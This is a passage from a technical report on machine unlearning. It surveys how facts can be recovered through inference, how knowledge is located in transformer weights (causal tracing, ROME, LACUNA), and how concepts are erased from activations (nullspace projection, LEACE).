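On Qwen, the benefit of the cut seems to outweigh its side effects in this case, but less so with other methods. With gradient ascent, unlearning the targets alone scored 0.80 on the chains. Adding the cut raised this to 0.93 but lowered the share of unchanged nearby answers from 0.89 to 0.75. The cut also became less effective as the number of targets grew. Averaged over five methods on Qwen, the chain score fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200, perhaps because the search had missed more of the chains. On Gemma, the search found 1,376 valid chains,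 whereas a search of a reference graph built from the novels found 2,794. Because all these scores come from multiple-choice answers, they can't show whether knowledge was removed or only suppressed.

Chains are one of several routes by which a model can recover a fact it was meant to forget. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) lists six, including using another name for the same thing, applying a general rule to a particular case, and eliminating the alternatives. Tests that ignore such routes overstate how well unlearning works. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) took correlated facts and the model's confidence into account, and found that current methods are often far less effective than they seem.

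### Facts that no document states

In the cases so far, the model had read the target fact at some point. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, asked whether a model could combine hints from many documents to learn a fact that had been censored from its training data. They call this inductive out-of-context reasoning, "out-of-context" because the hints appear in training but not in the prompt.

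In their main experiment, the researchers gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos code names such as "City 50337". They then trained GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on about 5,000 statements per city about its distance and direction from known places at least 2,000 kilometres away. No single statement identifies the city, but someone with a map could find it from a few of them. The researchers then tested the trained models on two kinds of question that were not in the training data. The models gave the city's real name correctly 56% of the time on average. In multiple-choice questions about local food, where the wrong answers came from neighbouring countries, they assigned the correct answer an average probability of 57%.

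Four other tasks tested different sorts of hidden information:

- **Coins.** Models saw the results of individual flips. To tell a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from an 80% one with 90% confidence, they would need at least 122 flips. The probabilities they gave afterwards revealed the right coin for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models.
- **Functions.** After training on single input-output pairs, models could write the definition of simple functions such as $x + 14$, but had trouble with more complicated ones.
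- **Mixtures of functions.** Here the examples came from two functions without names. Models identified the pair more often than chance, but not reliably.
- **Parity.** Models saw the parity of groups of variables and gave the correct value of single variables an average probability of 80%.

GPT-3.5 did worse when Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the training examples in its prompt, without letting it reason in writing, than when they trained it on the examples. They take this as a sign that the models had worked out the hidden facts during training, rather than recalling the examples and combining them when asked.

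GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the tasks the team tried with both, which suggests that the ability grows with scale, although the two models may differ in other ways. Later results point in the same direction. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes work in which models could report behaviour they had learned in training, though nobody had described it to them.

The experiments show that filtering out every statement of a fact from the training data may not be enough to keep a model from learning it. But they don't show that a model could reconstruct a method for making a pathogen from scattered laboratory protocols. Each hidden fact was simple and had thousands of examples devoted to it, with little else in the training data to obscure them. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of the time were unlikely to manage the far more complex reasoning that a dangerous case would require.

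### Knowing two facts without combining them

Models are much worse at combining facts when they can't write out their reasoning. Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ImplicitHop* with questions such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?", which requires two facts, or hops. They first checked that the models knew each fact separately, and switched off written reasoning. Three large open models (DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron) answered 37–64% of two-hop questions from memory, and at most 12% of questions with four or more hops. When the prompt supplied the facts under invented names, all three answered every two-hop question correctly.

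Smaller models can struggle to use facts even when the prompt states them. *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* (2026) describes a test of models with up to 8 billion weights, trained on up to a trillion tokens of general text. The prompt gave three people's birth years, said which other people were born in the same years, and asked when one of those other people was born. The best models scored about 50%, compared with 33% for guessing among the three years, and they lost most of that advantage when 500 tokens of other text came first.

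According to earlier studies summarised in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), one reason for such failures is that a model often retrieves the linking item (here Steven Spielberg) but doesn't use it in its later layers. This limitation depends on the network's design and training. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested networks on questions whose linking item had never appeared in a two-hop training example. A standard transformer answered almost none of them. Two variants of a network that passes the linking item through its layers a second time, as a token, answered them almost perfectly when trained to predict only the answer. When such a network is trained to predict every token, as language models are, its accuracy on these questions rises and then falls.

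These results give little reassurance to someone who wants to delete a fact. A model that reasons in writing can write the first fact into its context and then recall the second, and it combines facts well once they are in context. A person can also ask for the two facts separately and combine them.

### Does good generalisation prevent forgetting?

Together, these findings suggest a general argument against removing arbitrary sets of facts. It has three premises:

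1. Some facts that we want to keep jointly imply a fact that we want to remove.
2. The model, or someone using it, can draw the inference.
3. We can't block that one inference without damaging the general ability to make inferences.

If all three are true, we can't remove the fact without also losing something we wanted to keep, either one of the supporting facts or the ability to reason. The second premise becomes true more often as models get better at inference.

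The first premise is about the facts themselves, not neural networks. It clearly holds for family trees but not for many other kinds of facts, such as the years of unrelated events. The second premise is weak when the model must reason through many steps without writing them down, but strong when it can write them down or a person does the reasoning.

None of these studies tested the third premise directly. A network can learn exceptions, since a refusal is one. But this exception would have to cover every way of asking for the fact and every way of inferring it, while leaving the same kind of inference intact everywhere else. Training favours regularities, so such a narrow exception would probably fail when someone rewords the question, or disappear after brief retraining. The premise matters only when the model draws the inference, because no change to the model's reasoning can stop a user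 from drawing it.

The argument allows for removing facts that have few connections to the rest. Suppose we draw each fact as a point and connect those that help to imply one another. A cluster with only a few outside connections can be removed with little effect on other facts. A private person's telephone number has few such connections, as does the plot of an obscure novel. But the weights may continue to hold such facts even after an attempt to remove them. Deeb and Roger chose facts that don't imply one another, and retraining still recovered most of them.

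### Where should the boundary go?

Dangerous knowledge is rarely isolated from useful knowledge. To write secure software, for instance, a model has to understand how attackers exploit insecure software. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues consider removing a model's ability to make bioweapons while preserving its knowledge of general biology. They doubt that anyone can draw a clear line between the two, or identify all the training examples responsible for each. They also point out that if someone extracts forbidden knowledge from an unlearned model, the unlearning hasn't necessarily failed, because the model may have inferred that knowledge from what it was permitted to keep.

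This is a problem when the data-filtered model is used as a standard of comparison. If a model that never saw the forbidden documents can infer their content, an unlearned model that does the same meets the standard, even though nobody wanted that result. Siddiqui and colleagues avoided the problem by removing particular images from small image classifiers, where the correct result is clear.

*GONE* (2026) tests an unlearning method that tries to preserve neighbouring facts while it removes the target. On an existing benchmark about real people and things, accuracy still fell on neighbours closely related in meaning to the target. *GONE* therefore proposes tests based on knowledge graphs, where the test's builder decides which facts count as neighbours. This makes the measurement cleaner, but a developer removing a real subject still has to decide which facts to remove and which to keep.

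### Many circuits or one algorithm?

How narrow a model can become may depend on what makes it capable. Michaud and colleagues describe two possibilities. A model may seem general because it has learned many separate circuits, each for its own task. In that case, we should in principle be able to copy only the circuits for one task into a small model. Alternatively, its ability may come from a single general algorithm that it applies to everything, in which case a narrow model as strong as a general one may be hard to build.

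Neither picture fits all the evidence. If a single algorithm had free access to everything the model knows, the model should not fail half of the two-hop questions for which it knows both facts. Yet a model that had learned only distances to City 50337 could answer questions about the city's food, so skills it had learned elsewhere could use what it had stored. Perhaps facts are stored fairly separately, while much of the machinery that uses them is shared.

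If so, it should be easier to deprive a model of facts about chemistry than of the ability to reason about chemistry, because the model would use the same ability for other subjects. A user could then put the missing facts into the prompt, and Detkov and colleagues found that models combine facts best when the facts are given there.

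## Finding where knowledge sits in the weights

If a model stores facts fairly separately, some weights should matter more to one fact than to others, and a developer could try to change only those weights. Finding these weights is called localisation. Most attempts have focused on the MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of the weights in a standard transformer layer.

### MLP layers as key–value memories

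Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed a way to read the two matrices of an MLP. Each of its intermediate units has a row $k_i$ in the first matrix, its key, and a row $v_i$ in the second, its value. Leaving out constants, the layer's output for an input vector $x$ is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

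The better $x$ matches a key, the more of the corresponding value the layer adds to the residual stream. This description only restates the calculation, so it is just as correct for an untrained network. Finding out what the keys and values contain requires experiments.

To find out, the team studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 keys per layer. They picked 160 keys at random, collected the 25 sentence beginnings that activated each key most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. In the lower layers, the sentence beginnings often shared only their last word, such as "substitutes". In the upper layers, they more often shared a subject, such as television shows.

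The team checked which next token each value favoured most. In the upper layers, up to 3.5% of the values favoured the token that had followed their key's strongest example in the training text, compared with 0.0004% for random guessing. In the first ten layers there was almost no agreement.

Few of these memories look like single facts, and they rarely act alone. A typical input activated 10% to 50% of a layer's keys, or roughly 400 to 2,000. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top-ranked token was not the top-ranked token of any individual value. Deleting one key and its value would therefore slightly change many predictions, much like removing a unit from Hinton's toy network. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues for the claim in its title, but a unit can be easy to interpret and still hold only a small part of any fact.

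### Tracing a fact to its layers

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for whole layers instead of single units. Their method, causal tracing, measures which activations a model needs in order to recall a fact. Take the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should lead to "Seattle". The method runs the model three times:

1. It runs the model normally and records every activation.
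2. It adds random noise to the token vectors for "The Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" much less likely.
3. It runs the model with the noise again, but restores one activation, at one position and one layer, to its value from the first run. The later layers then continue from there.

The importance of that activation is the amount of probability it brings back:

$$\text{effect} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{noisy}}(\text{Seattle})$$

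In GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. Restoring the activation at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6.

The team also restored activations in the lowest layers while holding the later MLPs at their noisy values. This restoration no longer had its effect, so the early information must act through the MLPs. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. This fits the two stages of recall described at the start of the report.

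### Rewriting a fact with ROME

Causal tracing only changes activations, so Meng and colleagues built an editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), to test whether the facts are in the weights of these MLPs. ROME changes only the second matrix $W$ of one middle-layer MLP. Here the key is the whole pattern of activity $k$ across the intermediate units, and the value is the output $Wk$, whereas in Geva's account each unit has its own key.

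Suppose we want the model to believe that the Space Needle is in Paris. ROME first computes the subject's key $k_*$ by averaging the activity at the end of its name over 50 short random contexts. It then searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the MLP's output at that token. A penalty discourages values that change how the model completes "The Space Needle is a". Finally, ROME changes the matrix so that $k_*$ produces $v_*$ and the outputs for other keys change as little as possible:

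$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1} k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1} k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The matrix $C$ records how the coordinates of keys vary together in a sample of Wikipedia text. The added term is a column multiplied by a row, which is what "rank one" means. If we multiply $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$, the denominator cancels and the result is exactly $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the output moves in the same direction, by a fraction

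$$\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} k}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

of the full change. In the simplest case, $C$ is the identity matrix and all keys have length one, so the fraction is the dot product of the two keys. A perpendicular key is unaffected, while a key with an overlap of 0.2 receives a fifth of the edit. Interference between overlapping directions thus limits how precisely anyone can edit a fact, even with a formula designed to minimise the damage.

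Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset of false statements they wrote for this purpose. The table gives results for 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL. The first two columns show how often the model assigned a higher probability to the false answer than to the true one. The third shows how often the true answer still had the higher probability for similar subjects that the edit should not have changed.

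| Method | False answer preferred | Same, reworded prompt | Similar subjects still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME also did well on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. In one example, the team edited GPT-2 XL to give Pierre Curie's field as medicine. The model then wrote that he had invented the first vaccine, but still described Robert Millikan, another physicist, as working in astronomy and astrophysics.

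However, the edit works in only one direction. Editing the model to place the Space Needle in Paris doesn't change how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", which needs a separate edit. ROME also edits only one fact at a time, and Meng and colleagues intended it as a tool for studying how models store facts.

### Does it matter where one edits?

ROME worked best, on average, in the middle layers and at the end of the subject's name, where causal tracing had also found the largest effects. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that the facts were stored there. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked whether causal tracing results and editing success also agree for individual facts.

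"Does Localization Inform Editing?" traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each of them at several layers. Edits did not work better in the layers where a fact had a large tracing effect, as they should if tracing finds where the fact is stored. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was -0.13 in layer 6, the one ROME normally edits in this model, and close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Many facts had their largest tracing effects outside layers 4 to 9, the usual range for this kind of edit, but edits within that range worked anyway.

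The 94.7% is less striking given that ROME's average score was above 96% in every layer except the last. There was little variation to explain, and most of it presumably came from the last layer. But Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with other editing methods, including fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes, and with other goals, such as erasing the true answer or strengthening it. In these analyses, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

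Their explanation is that many layers could store a given fact and some happen to do so. Since every layer adds to the same residual stream, an edit in one layer can outweigh what the others contribute. They find this somewhat puzzling given the evidence they cite that rearranging a transformer's layers does great damage, though Meng and colleagues had cited evidence that it does very little.

If the explanation is right, a successful edit can leave the original fact in the weights. That may be good enough for correcting an outdated answer, but not for removing dangerous knowledge, which would be suppressed rather than removed.

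Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, tested whether localisation helps with unlearning in two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, using questions about invented authors. They used each of three published localisation methods to select 10% of the MLP value vectors to change. In both models, changing a random 10% gave a better balance between forgetting and retention than any of the three methods.

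To check whether those methods had simply picked the wrong vectors, the team created a case in which they knew the right ones. They trained a model on the retain set, chose 10% of its value vectors at random, and then trained it on the forget set, updating only those vectors. They then ran unlearning on either the same vectors or a different random 10%. Across four unlearning methods and five random seeds, the results did not differ significantly, with every p-value above 0.3. They also tried training the altered model to match, layer by layer, the MLP outputs of the model that had never seen the forget set. Updating the wrong vectors worked about as well as updating the right ones.

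Lee and colleagues conclude that no unique set of weights has to change for unlearning to succeed. But their scores measure only what a model outputs and how easily a prompt can get it to complete a forgotten answer. When they changed the wrong vectors, the ones that had learned the facts stayed unchanged, so the changes elsewhere must have cancelled or bypassed their contribution. Anyone who undid those changes would get the facts back. The experiment is good evidence that location matters little for suppressing knowledge, but it leaves open whether it matters for removing it.

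### Choosing components by what they do

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, tested this more directly by retraining edited models to see what knowledge came back. They argue that causal tracing tends to pick the wrong components, those that extract a fact and turn it into an answer, because it measures effects on the output. Changing these components leaves the fact in the subject's vector, where others can still use it. Changing the earlier layers that put it there should work better.

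They looked for these layers in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, using 1,567 athletes from three sports. They trained probes to read an athlete's sport from each layer and selected the MLPs in the layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. Then they fine-tuned only those MLPs to assign the wrong sport to 16 or 64 of the athletes. For comparison, they did the same with components chosen by causal tracing, keeping the number of trainable weights equal.

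When the lookup layers were edited, the false answers carried over to multiple-choice questions more often, by over 40 percentage points. The team then retrained the models on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested them on the other half. Models edited in the lookup layers recovered about 20% of the missing information, compared with up to 63% for models edited in the parts identified by causal tracing. Probes on the early layers of the models edited using causal tracing could still read the true sport almost every time.

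The relearning result comes from a single task. For the CounterFact edits, retraining recovered nothing whichever components the team had changed, so the test couldn't distinguish the methods. The 20% is also hard to interpret. If it is plain accuracy, it is below the third that guessing among three sports would give, which would mean the models were still giving the false answers they had learned. That would show the edit lasted, but not that it had removed the true answer from the weights.

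Even so, Guo and colleagues offer a plausible way to reconcile the conflicting results. Changes in many different places can stop a model from giving an answer, but some are easier to reverse than others. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) is consistent with this explanation. It located weight vectors for hundreds of concepts in two open models and found that existing unlearning methods hardly changed these vectors and mostly kept the models from using them. Directly ablating the vectors removed the associated knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to attacks. According to Guo and colleagues, though, the paper found no method that could remove such traces without being told where they were.

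### Other ways to divide the weights

The methods so far select from layers, components or vectors defined by the architecture. If a network spreads one mechanism over many neurons and uses each of those neurons for several mechanisms, no selection of neurons will isolate that one mechanism.

Parameter decomposition tries to find better units. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces:

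$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

Each piece reads one direction of the layer's input and writes one direction of its output. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which is necessary if the mechanisms themselves are in superposition. A small helper network estimates how much each piece matters for a given input. During training, the method weakens the pieces rated unimportant by random amounts and penalises any change in the output. A second penalty keeps the number of important pieces small. If this worked on a language model, researchers could delete a piece that mattered only to questions about the Space Needle without affecting anything else.

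That paper's evidence comes from toy networks whose mechanisms the researchers already knew. The smallest stores five features in two dimensions, like the pentagon earlier in the report. Recovering known mechanisms is a useful check, but locating a language model's knowledge of biology is far harder.

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) studies language models of up to 7 billion weights. Curvature measures how sharply a model's error rises when its weights move from their trained values in a particular direction. Suppose one direction helps with all of 100 passages and has a curvature of 1 for each. Another matters to only one memorised passage, with a curvature of 20 for that passage and zero for the rest. Their average curvatures are 1 and 0.2. So directions that support general skills should have higher average curvature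 than directions that store individual passages.

Computing the curvature for every pair of weights would take far too much computation, so Merullo and colleagues approximated it for each weight matrix using two smaller matrices. One describes how the layer's inputs vary, and the other describes how the gradients at its outputs vary. If the inputs have variance $\lambda_i$ along one direction and the gradients have variance $\mu_j$ along another, the part of the weight matrix that connects those directions has a curvature of about $\lambda_i \mu_j$. The researchers ranked the parts by this product and deleted those with the lowest values.

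This sharply reduced recitation of memorised text, including passages nobody had specifically targeted. Logical reasoning and the ability to answer questions from a text in the prompt largely survived, but arithmetic and factual recall got worse. These results fit the idea that models store facts somewhat apart from the machinery that uses them. But curvature separates knowledge by how widely the model uses it, regardless of subject. Rare facts about case law and viruses would look much the same, so the method offers no obvious way to remove one and keep the other.

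### LACUNA, a test with known locations

We can judge whether a method finds the right weights in a language model only if we know which weights those are. Comparing localisation methods with each other shows only whether they agree. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) solved this by choosing, before training, which weights would store the knowledge. They used OLMo 2 1B and OLMo 3 7B, and the knowledge to be removed was personal data about invented people.

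They divided 1,200 profiles into six groups and gave each group its own 5% of the weights, scattered at random through most of the model. They then trained the models further on a mix of 4.3 billion tokens of ordinary text, 1.4 billion tokens about the invented people and 2 billion tokens of questions and answers about them. Ordinary text could change any weight, but text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group. With 1% or 2% of the weights per group, the models did not memorise enough of the data. Even with 5%, they memorised less than models trained without the restriction.

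Three groups became the forget set and three the retain set. The tests covered email addresses, phone numbers, birth cities and driver's licence numbers, each with 100 people to forget and 100 to keep. The items to forget were always of a different type from those to keep (say, email addresses and licence numbers), because some unlearning methods did badly when the types matched.

The team tested three existing methods: AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME; MemFlex, which uses gradients to select parts of the model to change; and SimNPO, which trains the whole model to make the answers it should forget less likely. A fourth method, OracleGrad, was given the locations of the weights that held the forget set and could change only those. It trained them to do worse on the forget set and better on the retain set.

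To measure precision, the researchers scored every weight by how unlearning had changed it, then calculated the probability that a random weight from the right set scored higher than a random weight from outside it. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They tried several ways of scoring the weights and reported the one that gave each method the highest precision. These are the results for email addresses. "Recalled" is the share of tokens in the forgotten answers that the model still got right, and MMLU is a general multiple-choice exam.

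| Method | Recalled, 1B | Precision, 1B | Recalled, 7B | Precision, 7B | Change in MMLU, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 0.500 | 37.1% | 0.500 | +0.2 |
| MemFlex | 36.8% | 0.500 | 1.6% | 0.500 | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 17.7% | 0.515 | 9.8% | 0.512 | −28.8 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6% | 0.915 | 1.6% | 0.911 | −1.5 |

The other three kinds of data gave almost the same precision scores. No ordinary method exceeded 0.516 on either model, even when it had suppressed nearly all the answers. A method can evidently change a model's answers without concentrating on the weights that learned them, which agrees with what Lee and colleagues found. SimNPO succeeded on the larger model but lowered its MMLU score by 25 to 31 points, depending on the type of data.

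Boglioni and colleagues then tried to recover the data. They retrained each model on other people's details, asked for every forgotten item 200 times, and counted the people whose data leaked at least once. For email addresses, AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked a lot, SimNPO less and OracleGrad least. For phone and licence numbers, SimNPO leaked as little as OracleGrad, despite its low precision. The retraining adjusted only the last two layers, following the same procedure that had taught the models to answer questions. Retraining all the weights might have recovered more.

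Some people's data leaked after both SimNPO and OracleGrad, which suggests that certain items are hard to unlearn whatever the method, although these comparisons rest on very few leaks. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reason why some items are harder to unlearn than others. In its experiments, the hard examples depended on longer pathways through the model that reached closer to the output, while the easy ones depended on shorter pathways in the early and middle layers.

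OracleGrad's precision of 0.915 is not an achievement in itself, because the method could not change any weights outside the set it was given. Its good results on forgetting and general ability are more informative, but it is unclear how much the location of those weights contributed, because OracleGrad also had a different training objective from SimNPO and far fewer weights to change. A fair test would have run OracleGrad on an equally large set of wrong weights, but LACUNA did not include this control. In Lee's experiment, the apparent benefit of localisation disappeared under the same comparison.

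AlphaEdit and MemFlex also scored at chance partly because of the test's design. Both methods select whole parts of the model, but the right weights were spread evenly over nearly all parts, so choosing one part over another could not raise their scores. The team did check precision within the selected parts and found no improvement. But if ordinary facts are concentrated in particular layers, as causal tracing suggests, these methods might do better on them than they did here.

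The most important limitation of LACUNA is that the researchers chose where the model stored the data. It shows that a model can learn personal data using a chosen 5% of its weights, and that current methods don't find those weights. It doesn't show that facts learned in ordinary training are similarly confined to particular weights. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that they may not be, and suggest that developers who have to train on sensitive data confine it to chosen weights from the start.

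## Erasing a concept from the activations

A developer who cannot find the right weights to edit can change the activations instead, so that later layers receive vectors without the unwanted concept. Researchers call this concept erasure. They developed it mainly to make models fairer, for instance by stopping a program that reads biographies from using a person's gender, and to test what a model relies on. Most experiments therefore erase a simple attribute, not a subject such as biology.

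### Removing one direction after another

Early attempts to remove gender from word vectors used directions that people had chosen by hand, such as the step from "he" to "she". Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, learned the directions from data. Their method, iterative nullspace projection, works like this:

1. Train a linear classifier with weight vector $w$ to predict the concept from the activation $x$.
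2. Replace every activation with $x - \frac{w^\top x}{w^\top w}\, w$, which has no component along $w$. The classifier now gives every input the same score.
3. Train a new classifier on the altered activations and repeat, until no linear classifier beats guessing the most common class.

On strongly male-biased and female-biased words, 35 rounds cut a linear classifier's accuracy from 100% to 49.3%. Ten rounds cut it to 54.4%, whereas removing ten hand-chosen directions cut it only to 80.7%. After all 35 rounds, a small nonlinear network could still identify the gender of 85.0% of the words.

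### When a linear classifier can only guess

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, worked out exactly when a linear classifier can find a concept. Let $X$ be the activation and $Z$ the label, written as a list with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class. They proved that no linear classifier has a lower average loss than the best constant guess if and only if

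$$\mathrm{Cov}(X, Z) = 0$$

so that no coordinate of the activation is correlated with any class. For coordinate $i$ and class $j$,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_i, Z_j) = P(Z = j)\,\big(E[X_i \mid Z = j] - E[X_i]\big)$$

The covariances are therefore all zero exactly when every class has the same mean activation.

One half of the proof assumes a convex loss, such as those normally used to train classifiers, for which the loss at an average prediction is never higher than the average of the losses. Replacing every activation with the mean of its class therefore cannot raise a linear classifier's average loss. If all the classes have the same mean, this replacement makes the classifier's output constant, so the classifier cannot have beaten the best constant guess. For the other half, if the means differ, we can lower the loss of a constant guess by adding a small linear term in the direction of the difference.

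The theorem explains why nullspace projection takes so many rounds. A trained classifier's $w$ usually doesn't point along the difference between the class means, so removing $w$ leaves part of that difference in place. With two classes, one projection along the difference is enough. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) found that this single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of nullspace projection, and disturbed the rest of the space less.

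### The smallest change that works

Even a single projection may change more than it has to. Of all the erasers that multiply by a matrix and add a constant, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) changes the activations least:

$$r(x) = x - W^{-1} P\, W (x - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean activation and $W$ is the whitening matrix, which makes the activations vary equally in every direction. $P$ projects onto the whitened directions that correlate with the concept. There is at most one such direction for two classes, and at most $k - 1$ for $k$ classes. (If the activations don't vary at all in some directions, a pseudoinverse replaces $W^{-1}$.)

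Rotating the whitened axes so that only the first few correlate with the concept shows why this is the smallest change. Each original coordinate is a weighted sum of the whitened ones, and an eraser has to set the weights on the first few to zero. Because the whitened coordinates are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, the average squared change is the sum of the squared changes in the weights. The change is therefore smallest when all the other weights stay the same, as they do in the formula.

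In a small example from Belrose and colleagues, the first coordinate and the label are each independently 1 or −1, and the second coordinate is their sum.

| Activation | Label | Second coordinate set to zero | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 0) | −1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (−1, 0) | 1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| (−1, −2) | −1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

Both methods erase the label completely, but the average squared change is 2 for the first method and 1 for LEACE. LEACE rebuilds part of the second coordinate from the first coordinate, which contains no information about the label. If the activations have a mean of zero and need no whitening, the formula is simpler, and *MidSteer* (2026) proves that LEACE is then the same as a common way of steering a model away from a concept.

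The difference can be large in practice. In an experiment on BERT in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), nullspace projection removed 738 directions and LEACE removed 41. BERT's score at predicting words fell from 57.0 to 17.0 with nullspace projection and to 48.2 with LEACE. Removing the same numbers of random directions gave scores of 9.2 and 56.5, so most of the damage from nullspace projection probably came from how many directions it removed rather than what they represented.

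The guarantee holds for a dataset as a whole, but not for every part of it. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that a linear classifier may be unable to predict gender across all biographies but still able to predict it among the nurses. Belrose and colleagues measured how much a profession classifier's success rate differed between women and men. LEACE reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when they retrained the classifier on the erased vectors, the gap rose back to 0.158.

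### Four points with the same mean

A concept can satisfy the theorem's condition and still be easy to read. Take the four points (±1, ±1) and label each with the product of its coordinates. The points labelled 1 are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and their mean is (0, 0). The points labelled −1 are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and their mean is also (0, 0). The covariance is already zero, so LEACE changes nothing. Yet a network with two ReLU units computes the label perfectly:

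$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 - x_2) - 1$$

| Point | Label | First unit | Second unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

A linear rule can do better than chance here if we measure accuracy instead of loss. The rule "1 if $x_1 + x_2$ is greater than 1, otherwise −1" gets three of the four points right. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes a similar gap for AUROC, which measures how often a score ranks a member of one class above a member of the other.

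The four points lie on a circle, and the label alternates around it. Concepts stored on curves can have the same problem. Suppose the twelve months are evenly spaced around a ring, and we want to erase the information about whether a month begins a quarter of the year. January, April, July and October are a quarter-turn apart, so their mean is the centre of the ring. The other eight months have the same mean, so a linear eraser would leave the ring unchanged.

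The result also depends on how we label the data. If the label is a number rather than a class, LEACE removes at most one direction. Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the character count as a curve that twists through about six dimensions, so erasing the count as a number would leave about five, which presumably still identify it. Treating every count as a separate class would remove the whole curve, along with anything else the model stores in the same dimensions.

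### Protecting against nonlinear classifiers

To hide a concept from every possible classifier, an eraser has to make the entire distribution of activations the same for each class, not just the mean. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) search for a projection that brings the distributions as close together as possible, and choose how many dimensions it removes.

In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) tested several erasers on BERT. They trained various nonlinear classifiers to predict the concept from the erased activations and took the highest accuracy. With the best earlier methods, this was still 8 to 14 percentage points above chance. Their own method, Obliviator, trains a series of small networks to reduce a measure of statistical dependence that is zero only when the activations contain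 no information about the concept. It lowered the accuracy to about chance, but also removed some of the information they wanted to keep.

The loss of accuracy depended on the model. When Obliviator used the profession labels to determine what to preserve, erasing gender from the vectors of a DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights reduced accuracy on professions only mildly, and less than it did for BERT. Akbari and colleagues conclude that more capable models separate such concepts better. The DeepSeek vectors also have more than five times as many dimensions as BERT's, which may partly explain the smaller loss. Restricting a general model is harder, because there is no single task to preserve.

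Erasing a concept hurts performance on a task more when the concept is correlated with the task's labels. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a classifier to tell happy tweets from sad ones, then erased information about whether the author wrote in African-American or Standard American English. When both dialects were equally common among happy and sad tweets, accuracy fell from 76% to 75%. When 80% of the happy tweets were in African-American English and 80% of the sad ones in Standard American English, it fell from 84% to 67%. Some of that drop is welcome, because the classifier had been using dialect as a shortcut. But 67% is well below the 75% in the balanced case, so the erasure probably removed information about sentiment too.

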